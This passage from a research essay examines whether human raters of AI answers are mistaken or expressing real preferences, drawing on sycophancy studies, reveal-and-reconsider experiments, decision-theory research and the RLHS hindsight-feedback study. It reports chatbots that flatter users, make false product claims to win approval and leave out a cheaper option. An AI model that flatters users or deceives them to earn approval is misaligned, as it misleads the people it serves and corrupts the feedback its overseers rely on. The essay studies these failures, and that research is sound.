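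Raters marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresents the material in the request. The shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Raters judged cautious answers more error-prone than answers written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer factual errors in them. The uncertain tone seems to have made raters suspicious. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

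Assertiveness also correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hosking and colleagues point out that an assertive tone might make an answer seem better, or a good answer might seem more assertive. An earlier experiment in the same paper makes the second explanation plausible. When raters saw an answer to a different request, they marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression had apparently affected their judgment of the facts.

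The study has no expert check independent of its authors. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own error marks are not strictly unbiased. They expected assertiveness to mislead raters, and they could recognize an assertive tone even with the instructions hidden. If they looked harder for errors in assertive answers, the raters' shortfall there would seem larger than it was. Outside experts who did not know the hypothesis would have provided a better standard, and how often they disagreed with one another would have shown how reliable that standard was.

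The hidden instructions also changed more than the tone. Models refused to answer 24% of the time when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% without an instruction. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, but the remaining answers still differed in length and content. A cleaner test would express the same claims in both a confident and a cautious tone. Because the people who scored quality never saw the list of errors, we can't tell from the 0.68 correlation whether they valued confidence for its own sake or took it as evidence of accuracy.

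### Evidence from newer models

The models in both 2023 studies are now several generations old, so their error rates should not be read as current. No one seems to have repeated the misconception experiment with human raters and recent models. Larger sets of misconceptions exist. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes EduFrameTrap, by Kasneci and Kasneci, which has 3,240 test items built from 360 families of misconceptions in six subjects. But its creators used it to test two AI models under pressure from a learner, and did not ask people to choose between the answers.

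Language models still often make errors with confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge, so a reader who relied on hedges would have missed most of the errors. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds the problem in several languages.

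A 210-person experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much wording can matter. Participants decided whether to accept an AI model's moves in a puzzle. With generic messages, they accepted 78.3% of wrong moves and 79.0% of correct ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. With hedged messages, they accepted 36.4% of wrong moves and 73.7% of correct ones. But the researchers had used the ground truth to decide where to hedge, so these hedges gave participants information about which moves were wrong. When the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, participants accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and 60.1% of correct ones.

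Students can also find recent chatbots' wrong answers plausible. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged which of GPT, Claude and Gemini had correctly solved problems about digital circuits. On seven questions where none of the models matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgments labelled an incorrect answer as correct. Since the students had no correct answer to choose, this figure doesn't show whether they would have preferred a wrong answer to a correct one.

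### Faults that spoil a set of pairs

If the supposedly wrong answer is right, a rater who chooses it is counted as mistaken, and the "correction" gives everyone false information. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they use may be true. Their hardest level includes the claims that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking and that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and a well-informed person could defend either one in some form.

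The difficulty measure makes this worse. Claims that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true went into harder levels, so any true claims included by mistake would tend to end up in the hardest level. Some of the verdicts behind the 35% figure may therefore have come from raters who were right. A researcher can reduce the problem by having several specialists check each claim without seeing the raters' verdicts, and by dropping any claim the specialists disagree on.

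An incomplete answer key causes a related problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared marks based on reference answers with more careful judgments of 624 answers. The reference-based marks wrongly accepted five answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references omitted acceptable alternatives. In a rater study, a wrong rejection like this would make a rater who correctly accepted the answer appear to have missed a flaw.

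Flaws can also be too easy to spot. A reversal rate only counts raters who first chose the wrong answer, as 80 of the 200 informed raters did in the worked example. If the flaw had been obvious and only ten had chosen the wrong answer, each of them would have moved the reversal rate by ten percentage points. A pilot study with other raters can identify pairs that mislead enough people to be useful. The error rate on these pairs is a poor estimate of how often raters go wrong in ordinary work, because the researcher has left out the easy cases.

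The flaws should also be equally plausible in the versions being compared. Otherwise, raters may seem to forgive errors in flattering answers when those errors were just harder to notice. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a multiple-choice test designed to vary how well known the wrong options were. GPT-4o gave each option a plausibility score from 0 to 100, and the paper checked that plausibility and popularity were only weakly related. A study of raters could do the same with plausibility and flattery, preferably using scores from people.

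If a true answer and a false one also differ in length or style, a preference between them may not be about truth. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the Claude 2 reward model scored polished sycophantic replies higher than bare denials such as "That seems wrong to me" 95% of the time. The sycophantic replies gave full explanations while the denials were a single sentence, so the result doesn't show that the model favored falsehood. The comparison with full corrections was much fairer.

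Flattery and error can be just as hard to separate. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes two chatbots, one designed to be more sycophantic than the other. On questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge found the more sycophantic chatbot more validating 90% of the time but more accurate only 23% of the time. That contrast is useful for studying how sycophantic assistants affect users, but if raters chose between these answers, they could vote for the sycophantic one because they liked the validation or because they missed the error.

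Matching the answers from the start is safer than correcting for such differences afterwards by assuming that raters like longer or more expert-sounding answers. In the matched pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time and the one with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. The effect of a feature evidently depends on the material.

Researchers can measure the effect of any remaining differences by including pairs of equally true answers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) does this with AI judges, which see the same correct answer with and without a bullet point in front and have to choose the one more faithful to the facts. Human raters could judge similar pairs, with the correct answer written once in its own style and once in the style of the wrong answer. If they prefer the second version, some may stick with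 the wrong answer after the correction because it reads better, and researchers should not count those verdicts as a preference for flattery.

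## Showing raters the truth after they have judged

The most direct way to inform raters is to tell them the fact they may have missed and ask them to judge again. This requires ground truth, so it works for a false claim about astronomy but not for praise of a bad poem.

### The procedure

Suppose a rater has compared two replies to the user who thinks the Sun looks yellow from space, and prefers the one that agrees. The full procedure has five steps:

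1. Record the verdict and the rater's confidence. The rater says which reply is better and how sure they are of that choice, and only then how likely each reply is to be correct. These can differ, since a rater may be certain of liking the friendly reply more while giving it even odds of being right.
2. Reveal the truth and its source. The rater reads "From space, the Sun looks white", with a link to an astronomy textbook. Without a source, the rater has only the researcher's word for it.
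3. Check that the rater believes it, by asking again how likely each reply is to be correct.
4. Ask for the verdict again, in the same words and on the same scale. A rater who still picks the agreeable reply but is now 55% sure instead of 95% has moved, although a count of reversals would miss it.
5. Ask why the verdict changed or stayed the same. The possible reasons should include some that are awkward for the researcher, such as "I don't believe the correction" and "I thought you wanted me to switch".

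Raters in the re-asking control group go through every step except the reveal. In both groups, raters' initial confidence helps to interpret any change in their answers. A rater who was 55% sure might have switched just from being asked again, but re-asking alone is unlikely to explain a reversal by someone who was 95% sure.

The main count should include every rater, even those who reject the correction and so never become informed. The control group also contains people who would have rejected the correction, but nobody can identify them, so dropping these raters only from the group that saw it would make the two groups less comparable. The researcher can report separately on those who didn't believe the correction.

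### People who reconsider their gambles

Decision researchers have used similar procedures since the 1960s to find out whether people who break a rule of rational choice do so by mistake. Much of this work concerns a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people choose between two options in a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Option A pays $1 million whichever ticket comes up. Option B pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11 and $1 million on tickets 12 to 100. A second version is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people choose A in the first version and B in the second.

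This combination violates the sure-thing principle. In each version, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B, so they should not affect the choice. Allais still thought the combination was reasonable. Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed the principle, made the same choices himself, then reconsidered and reversed one. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) open *When Choices Are Mistakes* with the passage in which Savage wrote, "I have corrected an error".

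MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave business executives a similar chance to reconsider. The executives made their choices, read arguments for and against five principles of this kind, discussed them with the experimenter for about half an hour, and could then revise their choices. In their review of this older research, Benjamin and colleagues report that most choices agreed with the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that the experimenter might have unintentionally steered the executives.

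*Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (Slovic and Tversky, 1974) used written arguments instead of a conversation. In the first experiment, 29 people answered a version of Allais's problem with no real money at stake, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. Few changed their minds, and violating Savage's axiom remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues call the results puzzling because participants found the argument against the axiom more convincing, yet most followed the axiom in Allais's problem. This is a reason to collect a second verdict from raters as well as asking whether they found the correction persuasive.

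Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly students, which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow. Under one rule, someone who picks a gamble from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is no longer available. An approved rule could be used to make a choice for the participant, with real money at stake. Each of the six sensible rules had an absurd opposite, which in this example would mean picking the other remaining gamble. About 85% of participants approved each sensible rule, and about 10% approved each opposite.

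The participants then made 33 choices between gambles, including many that had led people into mistakes in earlier studies. When their choices broke a rule they had approved, they saw the choices and the rule side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. A later online version with 500 participants tested only one of the six rules, independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle.

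| Conflicts with | Number of conflicts | Left both as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sensible rules, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the remaining conflicts, people made some other combination of changes. The laboratory results suggest that many of the original choices were mistakes, because people usually kept a sensible rule and changed their choices. They were more likely to drop a rule they had approved if it was absurd.

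The online results are less reassuring, because people changed their choices to fit the absurd rule as often as the sensible one. Only the quarter of participants who approved the absurd rule could have conflicts with it, and those who understood the task less well were more likely to approve it. Still, if the online study had tested only the sensible rule, all of the 31% would have looked like corrected mistakes.

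Benjamin and colleagues had students reconsider pairs of their own investment choices. Without stating a rule, they asked whether it made sense for the two choices in a pair to be the same or different. Students who wanted them to be the same picked which choice to keep, but could still change their minds and leave both alone or switch both. Among the 237 students who attended two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end.

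One kind of inconsistency did not become rarer, with a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, even though it was no longer available. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that these students may really want the rejected option to count, which would make this inconsistency equivalent to a persistent verdict.

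The second session, two to four weeks after the first, also helped to test whether students were revising their answers only to look consistent. If so, they would have had no particular reason to settle on the same answers both times. Their initial choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final choices agreed 72.2%. This small increase suggests that reconsidering brought students somewhat closer to a stable preference. A researcher could run the same check on raters by repeating the whole procedure a few weeks later with new pairs of the same kind.

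When students revised an inconsistent pair, they gave "I made a mistake when I first chose" as the reason 45.7% of the time, and 38.4% of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle, reasoning that thinking helped the students understand their preferences. In a study of raters, the second reason would be harder to classify, because the procedure may have changed what the rater valued. If it did, the naive verdict was not a mistake when the rater gave it.

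### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from comparing different rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule about removing a gamble, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence, and they left 47% of the independence conflicts unresolved. Slovic and Tversky's participants resisted an argument for much the same principle as independence, so the two studies' results are closer than Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall figure of 47% suggests.

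The studies also put different kinds of pressure on people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that first ask people to endorse a rule in the abstract from those that confront them directly. People who have endorsed a rule have their own reason to follow it, whereas people who read the experimenter's argument can simply disagree. But people may approve an abstract rule without seeing what it implies for a particular gamble.

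A correction about the colour of the Sun leaves less room for disagreement than either method. Raters can doubt the source, but they can't reasonably accept the fact and still think the agreeable reply is accurate. If they care about accuracy, they should reverse their judgments more often than Slovic and Tversky's participants did.

### Judging a chatbot after seeing the outcome

Raters can also learn the truth by seeing what happens when someone follows the chatbot's advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback given straight after a conversation depends on how well people expect things to turn out. A chatbot can raise those expectations with false claims and so earn approval for advice that later proves bad. Their method shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. They tested it mainly with AI models as evaluators, but also ran a study in which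 people judged twice.

In the human study, 200 people shopped in an imaginary online store. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking a chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing were told nothing new. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

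| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely showed that the chatbot trained on immediate feedback was worse than the other, but its average rating fell by more than a point after raters learned the truth. Liang and colleagues also scored the purchases, giving −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, while the other chatbot's customers averaged 0.43.

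The study has no control group that rated twice without learning anything new, but the second chatbot's ratings partly make up for this. Its users also rated twice, first on immediate satisfaction and then on long-term satisfaction, and their average barely changed. This suggests that neither being asked again nor the new wording lowers ratings by itself. But individual ratings could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The people who bought nothing could serve as a rough control, although they are not a random sample of shoppers.

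The larger limitation is that the instructions specified what participants should want. A participant who must have 8K resolution can't decide that a charming chatbot makes up for an unsuitable television. The lower second ratings are good evidence that people had approved a service without realising how badly it had served them. They provide little evidence about whether people would knowingly choose flattery, because the chatbot's false claims were about products, not the user. Participants also didn't take home real televisions, so returning one had no consequences for them.

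### The simulated evaluators

The simulations instead tested what a chatbot learns from each kind of feedback. An AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcome of each purchase and chose between the services of two stores. Liang and colleagues used these choices to train smaller models. In one set of runs, satisfaction and purchase scores were both on a scale from −1 to 1. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for purchases. Training on hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the purchase score to 0.18.

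These satisfaction scores come from an AI model simulating a customer. To check the model against people, Liang and colleagues had 30 participants judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice in all ten. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten is consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 75%. Matching the majority also doesn't show that the model reproduces the minority's judgments, which matter when the aim is to find out whether some raters like what others reject.

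In one of the simulations, a customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the store had two suitable models, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 model, which the customer bought. The customer could confirm that it had adjustable racks without learning that the chatbot had left out the cheaper model. Similarly, if raters in a human study are shown one error in an answer but not another, their verdict is only partly informed.

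Liang and colleagues also work out how much an evaluator can miss by judging too early. Suppose each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and the value of a single step lies between r_min and r_max. After the evaluator has seen N steps of the outcome, what remains can change the difference in value between two chatbots by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and the values range from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first day, but the effects of bad career advice might take years to appear. The calculation assumes that evaluators judge what they have seen without bias, and showing them the truth can make that harder.

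### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning a fact, that one knew it all along. A rater who was fooled about the Sun may sincerely say, "I knew it was white, I just liked the other reply." A researcher who relied on that explanation would mistake an error for a preference, so the procedure records beliefs before the reveal. The researcher can also ask raters afterwards to recall their earlier estimates. If a rater gave the yellow Sun an 80% chance of being right and now remembers saying 50%, their memory has shifted by 30 points. Some of that shift may be ordinary forgetting, which the researcher can estimate from the control group's memory errors.

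Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision or piece of advice by how it turned out, even when luck decided the result. Suppose a chatbot honestly says that a television's resolution is not specified, and the customer buys it anyway and finds that it lacks 8K. The customer may lower the chatbot's rating even though it disclosed the risk. If another chatbot invents the claim that the television has 8K and happens to be right, it may keep its high rating.

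To check for outcome bias, a researcher can vary the advice and the outcome separately. One group of raters sees honest advice followed by a good purchase, another sees the same advice followed by a bad one, and two more see false assurances followed by each outcome. If raters score the honest advice lower when the purchase goes badly, the outcome is influencing their judgment. A fifth group could learn what the chatbot knew when it gave the advice, but not how the purchase turned out. Luck matters more in deciding whether a particular rater made a mistake than in training, where it can average out over thousands of purchases.

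### Loyalty to the first answer

The main way to check whether raters are defending their first verdict is to compare them with the group described earlier, which reads the correction before judging. The researcher can also make it easier to switch, for instance by introducing the second question with "Some people change their answer at this point and others keep it".

Fatigue can make raters appear to stand by their verdicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to reconsider a given rule and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where making one's own choices cost $1 and people faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%. A rater who has read 20 corrections may likewise keep the original verdict just to finish the task. Researchers should limit the number of reveals, put them in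 random order and compare early verdicts with late ones.

### Wishing to please the experimenter

A demand effect occurs when participants do what they think the researcher wants. Asking people to reconsider an answer can cause one, because the request hints that something was wrong with their first answer. Benjamin and colleagues call this the central limitation of such methods. To address it, they used the placebo pairs described earlier and also let students give "I chose how I thought the experimenters wanted me to choose" as a reason. Students gave this reason for about 1% of revisions and 3% of refusals to revise, the opposite of the pattern a demand effect would produce. But people who want to please a researcher may not admit it, and Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on these answers.

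The mildest check on raters is an irrelevant reveal, the active control described earlier. It could state the Sun's distance from the Earth, in the same format as the correction and with an equally good source. If raters who read it switch more often than raters in the re-asking control, the act of presenting a correction is changing verdicts, apart from any effect of its content. However, this check can miss a demand effect that depends on a clear hint, because raters who notice that the statement is irrelevant can't tell which way the researcher wants them to move.

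A false reveal can hint at whether raters switch their verdicts to please the researcher. The researcher tells some of the raters who chose the accurate reply that the Sun looks yellow from space. A rater who trusts the source has a good reason to switch, so the researcher also checks what raters now believe. Suppose 35 of 100 raters switch, of whom 25 now think the Sun looks yellow and 10 still think it looks white. The 25 may have trusted a bad source, but the other 10 changed their verdict without changing their belief. If that is more than the re-asking control would predict, some raters are probably complying with the researcher, and some of the reversals after a true correction may be compliance too.

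False reveals mislead people on purpose, so they need ethical approval and should involve only harmless facts, never medical or financial advice. They should come at the end of the session, because raters who discover one will doubt every later correction. The researcher must then immediately tell raters which statement was false and why they saw it, and give them the correct fact with a real source. The researcher can check whether this debriefing worked by asking again what colour the Sun looks from space. Raters should also be able to withdraw their answers, and should not take part in later studies that depend on their trusting a correction.

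## Giving raters more time, sources, instructions or expertise

A correction can show that raters were mistaken, but not why. Raters may also find a flaw themselves if they have more time, access to sources, clearer instructions or more expertise. The change that helps them find it suggests what they were missing.

The rater who approved the faulty median function after trying it on 3, 1 and 2 could have made that mistake for several reasons. They may have been rushed, and with ten more minutes might have tried a list of even length. They may not have known what the median of such a list is and needed to look it up. They may have misread the task and thought they were judging how readable the code was. Or they may have lacked the skill, if only a programmer would think of testing lists of both odd and even length.

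Giving raters one kind of help often gives them another. Raters who search the web, for example, also spend longer on the answer, so researchers need a comparison group that gets the same extra time without the search. Extra time alone may not help, since thinking longer can't supply a fact the rater never knew. To separate the effects of time and sources, researchers need four groups: one with neither, one with extra time, one with web search and one with both.

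### More time

Some of the clearest evidence on haste comes from reading comprehension. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected timed and untimed answers to the same multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Timed raters read the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Untimed raters read the whole text and spent about an hour on 20 questions.

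Most of the timed raters failed to pick the right answer on 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Pang and colleagues then had three new raters answer a sample of the questions without the time limit. Their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the questions that most timed raters had missed and 97.0% of the others.

So more time can remove almost all errors caused by haste, but the study gives little evidence about how many errors in ordinary rating work are of this kind. Pang and colleagues paid writers a bonus for questions that timed raters got wrong and untimed raters got right, and they dropped questions that untimed raters found ambiguous or could not agree on. Chance also affected which questions entered the hard set, so a second timed group would probably have done somewhat better on them than the first. A rater who has 40 seconds for a long story also lacks facts as well as time.

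Giving raters slightly more time may help very little. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that raising a time limit from 60 to 90 seconds barely improved accuracy. A researcher who tried only that extension might conclude that time pressure was not the problem, even if the raters needed an hour.

Experts work under time limits too. *JudgmentBench* (2026) has lawyers rate AI-written legal work and asks them to try to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, even if they feel they need longer. Some tasks come with documents of over 100 pages, which the lawyers may skim. If two answers seem equally good, they should go with a slight preference even if it feels like "a coin toss". These skilled verdicts are therefore not the untimed expert judgments that Wen and colleagues have in mind for R*. Lifting the limit on a random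 selection of tasks would show how many verdicts depend on it.

Time pressure can also change how people use help. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The limit hurt the experts' performance when they worked alone, and made them rely more on the AI's estimates when they had them. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment about 7% of the time. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

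People who take longer don't always judge better. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their initial decisions than those who did not, but they made poorer use of AI advice and were less accurate. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) also found that people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, and reports a trend towards deferring more to wrong AI advice. In both studies, the people who took longer were also under more pressure, which may explain these results. To isolate the effect of time, a researcher would have to randomly assign how long participants spend and keep their pay the same.

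### Web search and other sources

Sharma and colleagues told their raters not to check facts elsewhere, so we don't know how many would have rejected the sycophantic replies after a quick search. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, give some idea of how much a search can help. They recruited 12 people at each of four levels of education to judge whether Chinese news claims were true, and divided them among four conditions. One condition offered no help and another allowed searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. For claims from before November 2023, accuracy was as follows:

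| Education | No help | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| Middle school | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| Undergraduate | 71.7% | 82.3% |
| Master's student | 73.0% | 85.7% |

Search raised accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points for the older claims and by 7 to 11 points for the newer ones. If participants were split evenly, each cell of the table would contain only three people, so one careful participant could shift a figure noticeably, but accuracy rose in all eight comparisons. The gap between the least and most educated groups widened from 14.7 to 17.0 points for the older claims and narrowed from 11.0 to 9.7 for the newer ones. Search seems to have supplied missing facts without making up for differences in skill.

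The claims came from websites that refute rumours, so some participants may have found a page that debunked the exact claim they were judging. That is close to having a researcher reveal the truth. Raters who check an ordinary chatbot answer have to find relevant evidence and work out what it implies.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this harder task at Google DeepMind. Their raters, who could all search the web, checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Raters working alone judged 69.3% of these correctly. A separate group, which also saw search results and quotations that the AI had selected from web pages, judged 73.3% correctly. Search results without the quotations did not reliably improve accuracy. Raters could already search the web, so their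 difficulty seems to have been finding the right passage.

This group did not see the AI's own verdict. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when that verdict was right, and raters did no worse than they had alone when it was wrong. But an AI can leave out evidence against its verdict when it selects quotations, so they are a less neutral source than a search engine.

The quotations also seem to have made voting more useful. In a later group that had quotations, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. In an earlier experiment without quotations, the majority was right on only 71.3% of the same sentences. This is consistent with unaided raters sharing the same mistakes, which voting cannot remove. But some of the later raters had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the difference.

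Searching can also reveal errors in verdicts that researchers already treat as ground truth. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran an AI fact-checker on two public datasets of claims that people had labelled. The checker disagreed with 15.4% of the labels in one and 18.0% in the other. After reviewing these disagreements, the researchers estimated that the checker was wrong on only 5.3% and 7.0% of the claims. The other disagreements came from faulty labels, ambiguous claims and similar problems. Because the researchers reviewed only disagreements, the review could only raise the checker's estimated accuracy, and it could not find claims that both the checker and the people got wrong.

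Some claims can't be checked with a simple search. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer into individual facts and looks each one up on Google. Huang and colleagues found that it correctly classified only 55.9% of the claims in long AI-written research reports. The evidence for such a claim is often scattered through a document. A rater who receives a few search snippets would face the same difficulty, so still endorsing a false claim after reading them wouldn't show a preference for it.

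### Clearer instructions

Raters may notice that an answer flatters the user and choose it anyway, because nobody told them that flattery counts against it. Developers can remedy this with little effort by telling raters to mark sycophancy down, showing them a few good and bad examples, and collecting ratings on prompts likely to elicit flattery.

Sceptics of the research on sycophancy expect these steps to remove most of the sycophancy, since ordinary people can easily recognise a chatbot that parrots a user's opinions. They think human feedback fails fundamentally only if raters can't identify the bad answer even with help, and if obvious remedies such as a warning don't work. They also point out that language models flatter users before any RLHF, when merely prompted to act as an assistant. Raters may therefore be failing to remove sycophancy rather than causing it.

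The argument is convincing for blatant flattery but much less convincing for persuasive falsehoods. Raters can't learn from a warning about sycophancy that the product of two irrational numbers can be rational. If half of the raters in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had received such a warning, it would probably have helped most with misconceptions they already recognised. Errors that remained despite the warning would be stronger evidence of a deep problem. A full test would also involve training one model on the warned raters' verdicts and another on the unwarned raters' verdicts, because the sceptics' prediction is about how the trained model behaves.

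The wording of the instruction affects what a reversal means. "Choose the answer that would serve the user best" explains the purpose of the task, so a rater who switches after reading it had probably misunderstood what to judge. "Do not choose flattering answers" is an order, so raters who enjoy flattery may switch to obey it, without having made a mistake or changed what they like.

Warned raters may also become suspicious of agreement even when the user is right. Suppose that raters choose the agreeable answer in 30% of pairs where it is wrong and reject it in 10% of pairs where it is right, and that after the warning these figures are 15% and 25%. If there are equal numbers of each kind of pair, the raters make just as many errors as before. They choose agreeable answers less often but are no better at telling good ones from bad. The warning would still look like a success in a study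 that included only misconceptions.

### What raters believe about the model

Instructions can also describe the AI model being trained, and this alone can change raters' verdicts. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who watches the car drive perfectly along the cliff may still prefer the longer road, because choosing the cliff road would teach the car to take it in future, and it may not always drive so well.

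In a simplified version, the safe choice is worth 0 and the risky one ends in either a gain of 10 or a loss of 10. If a rater believes the chance of failure is p, the risky choice is worth:

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

A rater who puts the chance of failure at 20% values the risky choice at 6 and prefers it. A rater who puts the chance at 70% values the risky choice at −4 and prefers the safe one. Both want the same thing and saw the same driving, but they give opposite verdicts. If the car would fail more than half the time, training on the first rater's verdict makes the car drive worse.

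Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error.

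Raters who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one rater from each group, the rater who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Raters who had seen neither video did not differ reliably from either group.

Attention checks cut the original 259 participants to 146, and the analysis used 46 raters per group. It counted only choices that raters made with extreme confidence. The crash may also have made danger more vivid to raters without changing what they believed about the car.

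The same thing could happen with chatbots, though this study did not test them. A rater who believes a chatbot can look things up may trust a precise statistic in its answer, while one who knows it can't may suspect the number is made up. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that developers tell raters about a model's known limits. In a comparison of naive and informed verdicts, both groups should get the same description of the model, or the difference in descriptions may cause some of the reversals.

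### Lay raters and experts

Medical advice can contain errors that only experts can spot. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer patients' questions from a health website. Four physicians rated the answers for accuracy. Lay raters then judged a selection of these answers, along with answers by doctors, without knowing who had written them. The raters called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

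These figures suggest that lay raters could barely tell good medical advice from bad, but an answer could be labelled low-accuracy without any physician calling it inaccurate. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough for that label.

The physicians' expectations may also have influenced their ratings, and the same risk applies to the error marks Hosking and colleagues made themselves. Three of the four physicians later rated the doctors' answers too, knowing which answers came from the AI, and scored the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, rated the two kinds about equally. A study that relies on experts for ground truth should hide the source from them as well as from lay raters.

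Experts may also have different tastes from lay raters. Shekar and colleagues' lay raters found even the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, with average scores of 4.48 and 3.97 out of 5. Some lay raters may have approved an answer because it was clear, while physicians may have given more weight to what it left out. A difference between expert and lay ratings is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a change in one rater's judgment, because one rater's tastes are more likely to stay the same.

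The problem is greater where quality is partly subjective. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay raters scored AI-written emotional support on three qualities labelled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.40 for Endorse. Lay raters' agreement, on a closely related measure, was 0.27 for Soothe and 0.08 for Endorse. The experts may have perceived something that the lay raters missed, or their training may have taught them to value the same things. Experts can also disagree without any of them being mistaken. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts on subjective questions as something to study rather than noise to remove from the data.

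A researcher can separate knowledge from taste by giving lay raters the relevant fact without the expert's opinion, such as "This dose is twice the recommended maximum". Suppose 60% of lay raters and 10% of experts approve an answer, and lay approval falls to 25% once the lay raters know the fact. The fact then accounts for 35 points of the 50-point gap between the groups. The other 15 could reflect taste, or a failure to see why the dose matters.

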